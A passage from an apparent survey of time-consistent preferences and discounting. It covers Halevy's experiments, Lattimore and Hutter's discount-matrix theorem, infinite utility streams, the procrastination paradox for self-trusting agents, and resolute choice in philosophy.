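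Ines's preference for birthday champagne in the previous section violates stationarity but is time consistent, because she will still agree with it the next day. Schwarz therefore finds some intuitive appeal in time consistency, but none in stationarity.

Halevy needed to question the same people twice to test all three conditions. He used first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia, whose weekly classes made it easy to pay them later and for them to trust that he would. Each student filled in lists of choices between $100 and a payment one week later, which rose from $99 to $110 in one-dollar steps. The $100 was immediate on one list and came after four weeks on another. The point at which a student switched to the later payment showed how much extra she required to wait a week. Four weeks later, the students filled in the list for immediate payment again. Similar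 lists offered $10. Four students in each class received payments from the $100 lists, and the rest from the $10 lists.

A coin toss decided whether the first or the second set of answers counted for the payments in weeks four and five. This gave students a reason to take both seriously, but also a possible reason to match them so as to reduce the risk. Halevy therefore ran a second experiment with a gap of five weeks, in which only the later answers counted and students didn't know beforehand what the second part would contain. Because two conditions imply the third, only five patterns are possible. For the $100 lists he found:

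| Conditions that the student's answers met | Main experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 41 | 22 |
| Only time invariance | 12 | 6 |
| Only stationarity | 25 | 12 |
| Only time consistency | 15 | 3 |
| None | 24 | 16 |
| Total | 117 | 59 |

In the main experiment, 48 per cent of students were time-consistent, as were 42 per cent in the second. If switching points one line apart count as equal, the figures rise to 60 and 56 per cent. Only 3 students in the main experiment and 5 in the second showed the textbook form of present bias, in which a student is more impatient about immediate payments on both occasions and changes her mind as a result. The 25 students who met only stationarity would have passed a one-day test, but they later changed their minds.

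Not all of these changes are of Strotz's kind, since the students' circumstances may have changed. In Halevy's main experiment, 25 students took every immediate $100 payment on at least one occasion, and only 4 of them were equally impatient both times. He suspects that many were short of cash. Of the remaining students, 55 per cent were consistent. The students whose choices satisfied only time consistency may have doubted that later payments would arrive, or that they would be in class to collect them.

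The results make it hard to infer inconsistency from answers given on a single day, but they are weaker evidence about how people discount enjoyment. People can borrow against money or save it, and filling in a list carelessly also looks like a change of mind. Halevy discusses an experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger in which people were inconsistent about when to do tedious work, though not about money. He attributes the difference to the design, in which people made their first decisions about work in a laboratory and the later ones online. His own experiment can't settle this because it didn't include any work tasks.

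### The discount matrix

Strotz's theorem is about sliding weights. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, dropped that restriction and let an agent use a new list of weights at every step. A person might, for example, become less short-sighted with age. They write d_t^k for the weight that the agent at time k gives to a reward at time t, and put the lists side by side in a table, the discount matrix, with one column for each time of judging. For the sliding weights 1/(1 + delay) it begins like this:

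| Reward arrives at | Judged at time 1 | Judged at time 2 | Judged at time 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

They call a discount matrix time-consistent if, in every possible environment, the agent at one time and the agent at another would choose the same policy for all the situations that both still have ahead of them. Their main theorem is that this holds exactly when each later column is a rescaling of the first. For every k there has to be a positive number α_k such that

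d_t^k = α_k · d_t^1 for all t from k onwards.

The matrix above fails the test because its second column is 2 times the first in the row for time 2, but 1.5 times the first in the row for time 3.

One half of the proof is short. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies every plan's value by that number, so the best plan stays the best.

For the other half, Lattimore and Hutter consider an environment with a single choice between a reward at time t1 and another at time t2. Suppose the agent's first weights for these times are 0.6 and 0.5. If the rewards are 0.5 at t1 and 0.6 at t2, both are worth 0.3 to it. If its weights have become 0.9 and 0.6 by the time it has to choose, the earlier reward is worth 0.45 and the later one 0.36. With a slightly larger later reward of 0.61, the agent at first plans to take the later reward but ends up taking the earlier one. An agent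 that never changes its plans in any environment must therefore keep the ratio between the two weights the same. Since this is true of every pair of times, each weight in the column must be the agent's first weight for that time multiplied by the same number, α_k.

Strotz's result follows from two equations. If the weights slide, the second column is the first one moved down a row, so d_(t+1)^2 = d_t^1. If they are also consistent, d_(t+1)^2 = α_2 · d_(t+1)^1. Together these give d_(t+1)^1 = d_t^1/α_2. Each weight is therefore the previous one multiplied by the same factor, 1/α_2, which is geometric discounting.

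### Weights fixed to the calendar

Any list of weights is consistent if the agent attaches each weight to a date and keeps it there. If Ines gives a reward on day t the weight 1/(1 + t), always counting from day 0, then on day 0 the reward of 100 on day 30 is worth 3.23 and the 110 on day 31 is worth 3.44, as before. On day 30 these values are unchanged, so she waits. An agent that gives equal weight to everything up to a fixed date and none to anything after it is also consistent, but one that always looks the same number of steps ahead is not.

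In Halevy's terms, sliding weights satisfy time invariance. If they also satisfy time consistency, they must satisfy stationarity, which for a weighted sum means the weights are geometric. Weights fixed to dates satisfy time consistency but not time invariance. With these weights, Ines takes 100 now over 110 tomorrow if offered the choice on day 0, but waits for the 110 if offered it on day 30. She never breaks a plan, but her patience depends on how long ago day 0 was, and it may be hard to justify one starting date over another.

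*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) describes an agent that discounts because a reward may become unavailable. If the risk per day is constant and known, the probability that the reward is still there falls geometrically. If the risk is constant but unknown, that probability can follow a hyperbolic curve, because the agent lowers its estimate of the risk the longer the reward survives. For one choice of initial beliefs, the probability at time t is exactly 1/(1 + t).

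Such an agent begins with the same weights as the Ines who changed her mind, but behaves differently. If the reward is still available on day 30, it has a 31/32 chance of lasting another day, so waiting for the 110 is worth about 107, and the agent waits. To predict a reversal, one therefore has to know both that the weights on day 0 are hyperbolic and whether the curve starts afresh each day.

In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (2017), Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues simulated both sorts of agent. At each step an agent could take a reward of 4 or set off on a six-step route with a reward of 1000 at the end. At one setting, an agent with sliding hyperbolic weights planned to take the small reward once more and then set off. It made the same plan at all 200 steps, so it never set off. An agent whose weights fell with the date, as a power of t,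 took small rewards for about 100 steps, then began to collect large ones as well, and finally pursued only those. Despite this change in behaviour, the researchers recorded no step at which it departed from the plan it had just made.

### A reward postponed for ever

Lattimore and Hutter give a starker example of procrastination. At each step, an agent can move up and collect a reward, after which there is nothing more to gain, or move right and collect nothing at that step. The reward for moving up is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. The agent counts only the present step and the next, and gives both full weight. At the first step it compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, and moves right. At the second it compares 2/3 with 3/4, and moves right again. It always plans to collect the reward at the next step, so it never collects anything. An agent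 with geometric weights and γ at 0.9 waits twice and takes the 3/4, because after that the reward grows too slowly to justify another delay.

Programs that play games by searching a fixed number of moves ahead have the same kind of horizon. According to Lattimore and Hutter, this seldom causes serious problems, presumably because few games offer a prize that keeps growing until a player takes it.

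Small departures from consistency do little harm in any environment. To show this, Lattimore and Hutter measure the distance D(j, k) between the weights at times j and k by adding up the differences between them for every date that still lies ahead at both times. They then compare what the agent obtains, judged by its first weights, with what it would have obtained by keeping to its first plan. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss is at most

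ε + D(1, t) + D(1, 2) + D(2, 3) + ... + D(t − 1, t)

where t is the first time at which no more than ε of the original plan's expected value is still to come. If all these distances are 0.001 and t is 100, the agent loses at most 0.1 plus ε. Rounding errors in geometric weights are therefore harmless. So is ignoring everything beyond a distant enough horizon. With γ at 0.9 and a horizon of 100 steps, the distances add up to less than 0.001.

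For the agent with the two-step horizon, each distance between neighbouring columns is 1, and the bound puts no useful limit on the loss. Lattimore and Hutter also construct a case in which the loss comes close to the bound, so small differences can add up over a long time. The bound is useful only if the columns are on a common scale, because halving all the weights in one column makes the distances large without changing any decision.

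### A game against one's later selves

Lattimore and Hutter treat an agent that knows its weights will change as a series of players, one for each step. Each player chooses a single action and judges the whole outcome by its own weights. In their example, the first player can take a reward of 4 at once, or take 1 and let the second player choose what follows. The second player can then take 3 and stop, or take 1 now and 3 at the following step.

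The first player gives the three steps weights of 2, 1 and 2. Taking the 4 is worth 8 to it, the sequence 1, 1, 3 is worth 9, and the sequence 1, 3 is worth 5. But the second player gives the last two steps weights of 3 and 1, so taking the 3 is worth 9 to it and waiting is worth 6. The first player can foresee this, so it takes the 4. A naive agent would plan on the sequence worth 9, then take the 3 at the second step and end up with 5.

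Working backwards leads to what game theory calls a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a policy from which no player would want to depart at its own step, given what the others will do. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one exists even when the steps never end, provided that the value still to come shrinks towards zero. They cut the problem off after more and more steps, solve each finite version backwards, and show that some of the solutions converge to a policy that works for the endless problem. They also show that no single list of weights reproduces such a policy in every case. Strotz's idea of replacing the true discount function with a geometric one therefore can't work in general for agents that act step by step.

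There can also be more than one equilibrium. The agent that kept postponing its reward has exactly two. In one, it moves up at every odd step, so it collects 1/2 immediately. In the other, it moves up at every even step, so it waits once and collects 2/3. A player does best to move up if it expects the next player to wait, and to wait if it expects the next player to move up. The first player prefers the second equilibrium and can perhaps select it by moving first. But the theory doesn't require the later players to follow that equilibrium, and Lattimore and Hutter take this as another reason to give an agent consistent weights from the start. An agent that could rewrite its own discount function might give itself consistent weights.

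Skalse and Abate found similar difficulties in environments that are certain to end. Sophisticated policies always exist there, but they can differ in value, and a policy that chooses at random between the actions of two sophisticated policies may not be sophisticated.

### Learning with other discount functions

Most reinforcement learning uses geometric weights, partly because they make the calculations simple. The value of a state is then the same whenever the agent reaches it, and a single table or neural network can store it. With other weights, Schultheis and colleagues show, both the value and the best action depend on the time as well. If d_t is the weight for a reward t steps after the start, the value of taking action a in state s at time t is

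Q_t(s, a) = R(s, a) + (d_(t+1)/d_t) · max over a' of Q_(t+1)(s', a')

where R is the immediate reward and s' the next state. With geometric weights the fraction is always γ and the time drops out. With 1/(1 + t) it is 1/2 at the first step and 10/11 at the tenth. This formula fixes the weights to the start of the task, so by Lattimore and Hutter's theorem the agent keeps to its plan.

In 2019, William Fedus and colleagues had tried to avoid the dependence on time. Averaging γ^t over all values of γ between 0 and 1 gives the hyperbolic curve 1/(1 + t), so they had an agent learn values for many γ at once and combine them. Their agent chooses its action from the state alone, so it applies the curve from its start at every step, which makes it a naive planner in Strotz's terms. Schultheis and colleagues object that its policy can't represent preferences that change with time.

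Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, add time to this method and compare the two versions, both with hyperbolic weights, on 50 Atari video games. Their version did better in 39 of them, with a median improvement of 18 per cent. It also did better than an agent that received the time as an input but still restarted its weights. This supports their explanation that the restarting causes the worse performance, though they trained each agent only three times per game. They call their agent "time-consistent" in the sense that it carries out the plan that is best by its weights at the start, but sliding hyperbolic weights are still inconsistent.

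Moghimi and colleagues mainly wanted to separate impatience from caution. A cautious agent cares about how much its total reward might vary, so its next decision can depend on what it has already collected. They therefore let the policy depend on a running total of past rewards as well as on the state and the time. In one example, an agent on a grid must commit to one of six targets. The nearest pays 40 or nothing with equal chances, the fourth pays a certain 20, and the farthest pays 40 or 30 with equal chances. They combined three levels of caution with geometric and hyperbolic weights, and the agent chose a different target under each of the six combinations. Changing from geometric to hyperbolic weights made the risk-neutral agent choose a nearer target but both cautious agents choose a farther one. Hyperbolic weights fall faster at first and more slowly later, so whether they make an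 agent seem more or less patient depends on which targets it was already considering.

In an endless task, the weights 1/(1 + t) add up to infinity, so a steady reward has infinite value. Schultheis and colleagues avoid this with a steeper hyperbolic curve. But the ratio d_(t+1)/d_t still approaches 1, and the usual proof that repeated updating settles on the right values works only if this ratio stays below a fixed number less than 1. Moghimi and colleagues therefore cap the ratio, which makes the weights geometric after a certain time.

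Non-geometric discounting also makes it harder to infer what an agent wants from its behaviour. Someone who walks past the gym in Skalse and Abate's example may be impatient or may hate exercise. If exercising were worth −40 instead of −16, a sophisticated agent with hyperbolic weights would still go home. Without discounting, the change would lower the value of joining and exercising from 13 to −11, so a patient agent should join in the original case but not in the new one. Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity is general. It remains even when the observer has unlimited data on agents that choose somewhat randomly, which reveals how close their decisions were. In nearly every environment that is certain to end, any reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour in the observed agent but different best behaviour under geometric discounting. This holds unless the agent's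 discounting and the geometric discounting reduce value by the same factor over the first step of delay.

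## From 1965: adding up value when the future has no end

Geometric weights make an agent stick to its plans and keep its totals finite, but only by counting later enjoyment for less. Anyone who agrees with Ramsey that this is indefensible has to compare endless futures without those weights, and a plain sum can't do that. If one future brings 1 at every step and another brings 2, the second is better at every step, but both totals are infinite, so comparing them doesn't show which future is better. Ramsey's method of adding up shortfalls from bliss works only when the total shortfall is finite.

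Economists therefore asked what properties a ranking of endless streams could have. Two seem hard to give up:

- Anonymity: rearranging finitely many steps makes a stream neither better nor worse, so (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) is exactly as good as (0, 1, 0, 0, ...).
- Pareto: a stream that is nowhere worse than another and somewhere better is the better one, so (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) beats (0, 0, 0, 0, ...).

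Most of this work is about fairness between generations, with each number standing for one generation's welfare. Zame (2007) points out in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* that the same two conditions also describe a single, perfectly patient agent.

Either condition is easy to meet alone. Geometric discounting satisfies Pareto. A function that gives every stream the same value satisfies anonymity, though it is useless, as *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020) points out. Anonymity must be limited to finite rearrangements. The streams (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 0, 1, 0, ...) both contain infinitely many ones and zeros, so an infinite rearrangement can turn the first into the second. If anonymity covered that rearrangement, the two streams would have to be equally good, but Pareto ranks the first higher because it is better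 at step one and the same everywhere else.

### Diamond's conflict

In 1965 the American economist Peter Diamond showed that anonymity and Pareto conflict with continuity, Koopmans's condition that slight changes have only slight effects. The conflict is easiest to see if any change counts as slight when it is far enough away. Consider the streams

(1, 0, 0, 0, ...), (0, 1, 0, 0, ...), (0, 0, 1, 0, ...), ...

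The streams (1, 0, 0, 0, ...), (0, 1, 0, 0, ...), (0, 0, 1, 0, ...) and so on are all equally good by anonymity. As the 1 moves further into the future, the streams come as close as you like to (0, 0, 0, 0, ...). Continuity then requires the all-zero stream to be at least as good as (1, 0, 0, 0, ...), but by Pareto it is worse.

One could reply that losing a whole 1 is never a small change, however distant the loss. Diamond's theorem allows for this, since it requires continuity only between streams that differ by little at every step. The proof then requires intermediate stage utilities, between 0 and 1. Suppose two streams both contain 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 somewhere, and differ only in that one begins with 1 and the other with 0. The better stream can be rearranged so that 1/4 comes first and 1/2, 3/4 and 1 fill the places that held 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. It then exceeds the other stream by only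 1/4, at four steps. With more finely spaced values, 1/100, 2/100 and so on up to 99/100, it would exceed the other by only 1/100 at any step. If both streams contain such values at arbitrarily fine spacings, the better one has equally good rearrangements as close to the worse one as you like. Continuity then makes the worse stream at least as good as the better one.

### No numbers, and no explicit ranking

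In 2003 the economists Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that, even without requiring continuity, no utility function can assign numbers to streams in a way that satisfies both anonymity and Pareto. This holds even if every stage is worth 0 or 1.

Their result follows from a counting argument. The fractions between 0 and 1 can be listed in a sequence, such as 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5 and so on, with one step for each fraction. Each number p between 0 and 1 then defines a stream that has a 1 at every step whose fraction is below p and a 0 at every other step. The stream for p = 0.6 begins (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...), and the stream for p = 0.7 begins (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, ...).

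Changing the first 0 in the 0.6 stream to a 1 improves it, so by Pareto the improved stream must get a higher number, which leaves a gap between the two numbers. But infinitely many fractions lie between 0.6 and 0.7, so the 0.7 stream has infinitely many extra ones and is still better than the improved stream. (If the added 1 falls where the higher stream has a 0, anonymity lets you move it.) The gap for 0.7 therefore lies entirely above the gap for 0.6. In the same way, every p must have its own separate gap, and every gap contains a fraction. There are more numbers p than there are fractions, so there can't be a separate gap for every p.

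With a weaker Pareto condition, a function exists in some cases. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, apply the condition only when one stream is nowhere worse than the other and is better at all but finitely many steps. For streams of zeros and ones, their method amounts to ranking streams with fewer zeros higher. All streams with infinitely many zeros tie, so (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) is no better than (0, 0, 0, 0, ...). They prove that such a function exists exactly when the set of possible stage utilities has no subset ordered like the integers, which run without end in both directions. If stage utilities can take any value from 0 to 1, there is such a subset, for example ..., 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, ..., so no function exists.

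An agent might manage without numbers if it could rank every pair of sequences. In 1980, the economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that complete rankings satisfying both anonymity and Pareto exist. He started with the pairs that can be ranked using those two properties alone. These don't include (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), because no finite rearrangement makes either sequence at least as good as the other in every position. He then extended the ranking to all the remaining pairs using the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume that infinitely many choices have been made even when nobody can give a rule for making them.

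Zame showed that no proof can avoid this reliance. Any such ranking would produce a set to which nobody can consistently assign a size. The logician Robert Solovay had already constructed a version of set theory that keeps the axioms nearly all of economics uses but contains no such sets of real numbers. Therefore, nobody can prove from those axioms alone that such a ranking exists.

Lauwers (2010), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reached a similar result for streams of zeros and ones. Any endless list of dates can be used to build two such streams. The first has ones from the first date until just before the second, from the third until just before the fourth, and so on. The second has ones in the stretches between. With the dates 1, 2, 3, 4, ... the streams are (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). A complete ranking determines whether the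 second stream is better.

Suppose the answer is yes. If you delete the first date, the first stream becomes (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) and the second becomes (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...). The new first stream is the old winner, and the new second stream is even worse than the old loser, so the answer is now no. Lauwers proved that you can always change the answer by deleting dates from any endless list of them. Nobody can construct a rule that behaves like this without something like the axiom of choice.

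The mathematician Hermann Weyl compared such existence proofs to being told that a treasure exists but not where it is, and Lauwers adds that in this case nobody will ever find it.

Such a ranking can strictly rank almost every pair. Greinecker and Nielsen give an example in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, a forthcoming correction to Zame's article. Zame had also claimed that any ranking satisfying anonymity leaves almost all pairs tied or unranked, and their example disproves this. His other theorems stand, so nobody can write this ranking down either.

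### Rankings that leave gaps

In practice, people use rules they can state and accept that some pairs will have no ranking. Von Weizsäcker's overtaking criterion compares running totals. In Zame's version, one stream is better than another if, from some step on, its running total stays ahead by at least some fixed positive amount. So (1, 1, 1, 1, ...) beats (1, 0, 1, 0, ...), and (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) beats (0, 0, 0, 0, ...). The criterion gives no ranking when the lead keeps disappearing. For example, (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) leads (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) by 1 after every odd step, but the two are tied after every even step.

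The fixed amount matters when two streams have the same total, as in Lauwers's comparison of (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) with (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...). The first is always ahead, so a rule that required only a lead would prefer it just because its reward comes sooner. Under Zame's version neither is better, because the lead shrinks towards zero. Even where overtaking does rank streams, no numerical utility function can preserve its ranking, as Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007) proved in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*.

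Long-run average reward is the limit of the running total divided by the number of steps. It fails Koopmans's sensitivity condition because it is unaffected by what happens in any finite stretch of time. A million zeros followed by endless ones average 0.999 after a billion steps, and the average keeps rising towards 1, the same value as for a stream of only ones, because the fixed loss is divided by an ever larger number of steps. A million ones followed by endless zeros have the same long-run average as zeros alone. The average can stay the same even after infinitely many improvements, if they become rare enough. A stream with ones at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and zeros elsewhere, has only eleven ones after 1,024 steps, and its average falls towards zero.

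In 1962 the mathematician David Blackwell found a more sensitive rule for agents that act repeatedly. It uses a discount factor γ but doesn't require choosing its value. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is best for every γ close enough to 1, and at least one such policy exists whenever there are finitely many states and actions. Suppose an agent can choose between the rewards (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 1, 0, ...), with only zeros after that. The second is worth γ + γ², which is more than 1 when γ is above about 0.618, so Blackwell's rule selects it. The long-run average doesn't distinguish them, because it is 0 for both. Putting more zeros before the two ones raises the γ needed, to about 0.993 for a hundred zeros, so no single γ is high enough for every environment.

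Zame calls the same idea the patient limit when it applies to streams, and lists it among the rules that treat all dates alike. But the rule still ranks (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) above (0, 1, 0, 0, ...), because 1 is greater than γ however close γ is to 1. It satisfies Pareto by retaining some impatience.

| First stream | Second stream | Overtaking | Long-run average | Patient limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
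| (1, 1, 1, 1, ...) | (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) | First | First | First |
| (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) | (0, 0, 0, 0, ...) | First | Neither | First |
| (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) | (0, 1, 0, 0, ...) | Neither | Neither | First |
| (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) | (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) | Neither | Neither | First |
| One 1, ten 0s, a hundred 1s, a thousand 0s, ... | (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) | Neither | Neither | Neither |

None of the three rules can rank the last pair. The first stream's average is about 0.91 after 111 steps and 0.09 after 1,111, and it keeps swinging for ever. Its discounted total is about 29 when γ is 0.975, against 20 for the second stream, but 112 against 200 when γ is 0.9975, and the order keeps reversing as γ approaches 1.

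### No best time to stop

An agent may have a value for every option and still have no way to choose between them. Suppose an agent that doesn't discount faces the growing reward of the previous section, which rose from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. It never changes its plans, but it has no best plan to keep to, because stopping one step later always brings more and never stopping brings nothing. The agent could settle for coming within 0.01 of the limit by stopping at step 99, where the reward is 0.99. But its utility function gives no reason to choose a margin of 0.01 rather than 0.001.

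Lattimore and Hutter's condition for equilibria, that the value still to come shrinks towards zero, also guarantees that a best policy exists. If rewards have an upper limit, geometric weights satisfy this condition in every environment. Without discounting, it holds only if the environment's rewards eventually dwindle away. Lattimore and Hutter find this approach somewhat elegant because such an environment can represent both impatience and the risk of waiting without a discount function, but an agent rarely gets to choose its environment.

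Average reward creates a different difficulty because it ignores any finite delay. Suppose an agent receives 0 at each step until it starts work and 1 at each step afterwards. Its long-run average is 1 whether it starts today or in a million steps, so delaying the start by one more step never lowers its average. But the agent can choose to delay at every step, in which case it never starts and its average is 0.

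### The procrastination paradox

In that example the agent has no reason to hurry. An agent that reasons about its own later decisions can go further and prove to itself that waiting is safe. Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Procrastination Paradox*, reports work on this problem from workshops at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, give a simple version. An agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, in which case it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step. It waits only if it can prove that waiting is good enough. It reasons as follows:

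1. If I wait, my next self will either press the button or wait.
2. It will wait only if it has proved that someone will press the button later.
3. I trust its proofs, so if it waits, someone will press the button later.
4. Either way someone will press the button, so I can wait.

The agent waits. At the next step it goes through the same argument and waits again, and nobody ever presses the button.

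A comment under *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, an Alignment Forum post, traces the mistake to a chain of reasoning with no base case. Each self relies on the next to press the button, and no self has to press it. If the universe were certain to end, or the agent had to count down from some number, the chain would have a last member and the agent would press the button. All these selves want the same thing, so it makes no difference whether the agent judges the future by its present values or its later ones. A best policy also exists, since pressing at any step would achieve the goal completely.

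In formal logic, the trust in step 3 is expressed as an axiom that whatever the successor proves is true. If the agent and its successor use the same theory, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a theory with this axiom contradicts itself. Standard set theory doesn't include the axiom, so an agent that uses standard set theory can't complete step 3 and presses the button. But for the same reason, the agent can't justify harmless changes to itself, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle in the literature on self-modifying agents.

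Fallenstein and Soares describe a compromise that uses a series of theories, each of which can prove only the one below it reliable. An agent that starts with the seventh theory can pass the task on at most seven times. Yudkowsky reports that if the series has no bottom and each theory proves the next one reliable, all the theories can be true only of number systems that contain extra "numbers" beyond 1, 2, 3 and so on. Such a theory can imply that someone presses the button at some step, even though nobody does at any ordinary step.

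The paradox also arises without proofs. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes a device that answers questions about the probable behaviour of agents, including agents that consult the device. Each agent must press the button if the probability that a later agent presses it is below 1. Otherwise, it may press or wait. If the device gave a probability below 1 that the fifth agent or a later one presses, the probability for the sixth agent onwards would also be below 1. The fifth agent would then have to press, which contradicts the assumption. The device must therefore always give a probability of 1 that a later agent will press, so the rules allow every agent to wait.

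One commenter on the post finds it hard to take the problem seriously, because many ways of reasoning fail in infinite cases and such cases seem unlikely to arise. Another replies that people see at once that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it, so the formal models leave out something they understand. This is a convincing criticism of the models, but it doesn't show that an agent with a limited lifetime would ever make this mistake.

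### The price of a remedy

If a 1 at step n stands for a press at that step, the agent's options are the streams from Diamond's conflict. The streams (1, 0, 0, 0, ...), (0, 1, 0, 0, ...) and so on are equally good, but they approach (0, 0, 0, 0, ...), which is worse. An agent that cares whether something happens but not when has a utility function that jumps at this limit. Benja Fallenstein suggested removing the jump by requiring that actions taken late enough make only a small difference to utility.

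Geometric discounting meets this requirement. Pressing now is worth 1, and pressing n steps later is worth γ^n. The agent can no longer justify waiting by showing that someone will press eventually, because that later press may be worth almost nothing. It has to show that waiting is at least as good as pressing now. Waiting is worth at most γ, which is less than 1, so the agent presses.

Discounting also makes it easier for an agent to trust a successor. If no step is worth more than 1, everything from step N onwards adds at most γ^N/(1−γ), counting the present as step 0. Fallenstein and Soares use a bound of this kind to turn a comparison of two endless plans into a series of finite checks. For every date, the new plan's value up to then, plus the most it could add afterwards, must be at least the old plan's value up to any date. With a suitable series of theories, an agent can keep trusting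 its successors indefinitely on claims of this kind, which say that no finite check ever fails. Fallenstein and Soares only sketch the argument, and it requires the discount weights and their total to be computable rational numbers.

The same bound limits how much an agent can care about the distant future. With γ at 0.99, everything from step 1,000 onwards is worth at most about 0.0043, so the agent would give up all of it for half a per cent of one good step now. A commenter on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* asks whether a wonderful civilisation that eventually died out could last long enough to be almost as good as one that never ended. If each step is a year and every good year is worth 1, an agent with γ at 0.99 would get 99 per cent of the value of the endless civilisation from its first 459 years. Raising γ to 0.9999 extends this to about 46,000 years, and the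 number of years is finite for every γ below 1.

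## From 1976: whether rationality binds an agent to its earlier preferences

The agents in the procrastination paradox all want someone to press the button, but planning is harder for someone whose later selves will want something else, especially if her own choice causes the change. The economist Peter Hammond gave a well-known example in *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice* (1976). A potential addict would most like to try a drug for a while and then stop. Her second choice is never to take it, and her last is to become addicted. But once she has started, she will prefer continuing to stopping.

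A naive agent starts, intending to stop, but becomes an addict, while a sophisticated agent foresees the addiction and never starts. The addict's preferences change, unlike those of the later self in the gym example.

Foresight makes her choices look odd to an observer. If the supply is certain to run out before she is hooked, she tries the drug, but if it is unlimited, she abstains. Her choice between these two options therefore depends on whether addiction, which she ranks last, is possible. She may also try to cut off her own supply. Yuengert points out that models that treat addiction as a rational plan fail to explain why people reduce their own options in this way. Models of a divided self can explain it, and they also give a reason for policies that limit access to addictive goods.

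Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagined a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants who farm it, but he expects to lose his ideals as he gets older. So he signs a document that will transfer the land automatically and that only his wife can cancel. She promises not to cancel it, even if he asks her to. Years later he has become conservative and asks her to cancel it.

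Parfit thinks she should refuse, even though someone who receives a promise can normally release the person who made it. He argues that the older man is, in an ethically important sense, a different person, and so can't cancel a promise made to the younger one.

Most people side with the earlier self in both stories, but perhaps only because they approve of what that self wants. Suppose a selfish young man ties up his fortune so he can't give it away when he is older and kinder. Few people would want his wife to enforce that arrangement. The stories are therefore weak evidence that earlier preferences have authority just because they came first.

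### Predicting what a later self will do

An agent can use her present preferences and predict her later choices as she would predict the weather. According to *Aggregating utility across time*, the most popular view is that she should treat her future self as she would treat a different agent. Schwarz agrees, and he also holds that present preferences should rank whole histories. Together, these two views turn every series of choices into a single choice made now.

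The main argument for this approach is that a plan is no use if the agent won't carry it out. In an example adapted from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, an editor invites a professor to write an article. Accepting and writing it would be best, and accepting without writing it would be worst. The professor could write it but expects to procrastinate, so she should decline. Declining can be the right choice even if she deserves criticism for being weak-willed, or for believing without good evidence that she is.

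A more serious difficulty is that two selves can predict each other correctly and still do badly. *Options and Diachronic Tragedy* (Hedden 2013) changes the nobleman's story to show this. The man will inherit $100,000 at 60. At 20 he can sign a contract that gives $50,000 of it to left-wing causes. At 60 he can give $50,000 to right-wing causes, whether or not he signed. At both ages he would rather make no gifts than two that cancel out.

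At 20 he prefers to sign no matter what he will do at 60, and at 60 he prefers to give no matter what he did at 20. He therefore makes both gifts and loses the whole inheritance for nothing. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

### Keeping to a plan because one adopted it

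In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen defended a way for such selves to cooperate. A resolute agent adopts a plan and then carries it out because she adopted it, even if she would choose differently if she were starting afresh. A resolute potential addict tries the drug and stops. She gets the outcome she ranked first at the start, while the sophisticated agent gets only the second. She also avoids whatever she would have had to give up to bind herself.

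Resolution helps most in the case of the two gifts. If the man resolves at 20 to make no gifts and keeps to this at 60, both selves prefer the result to what they would otherwise get. The older man can see that he benefits from being the sort of person who keeps to such plans. The addict's later self can't see any such benefit, because by her own preferences stopping is worse than carrying on, and it is hard to say why she should stop.

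In 1998 the philosopher Michael Bratman, who gives plans a large role in his theory of rationality, objected that a person controls only what she does from now on, and that any benefit she got from making a plan is already in the past. Hedden's analysis of the two gifts suggests a similar reply. Suppose the man decides at 20 to make only the left-wing gift and believes he will stick to that decision. At 60 he changes his mind and makes the right-wing gift as well. According to Hedden, both decisions may have been rational, and the man was merely wrong at 20 about what he would do later.

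McClennen's agent must also be able to make a resolution at 20 that will settle what she does at 60, and not everyone can do this. If someone can, and knows it, then even an agent who only predicts her later choices should take this into account. Hedden agrees that it would then be irrational to leave the later gift undecided. But this follows from what the agent wants and believes at 20, so it doesn't require a rule that earlier plans have authority over later selves.

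### Requirements that apply at a single time

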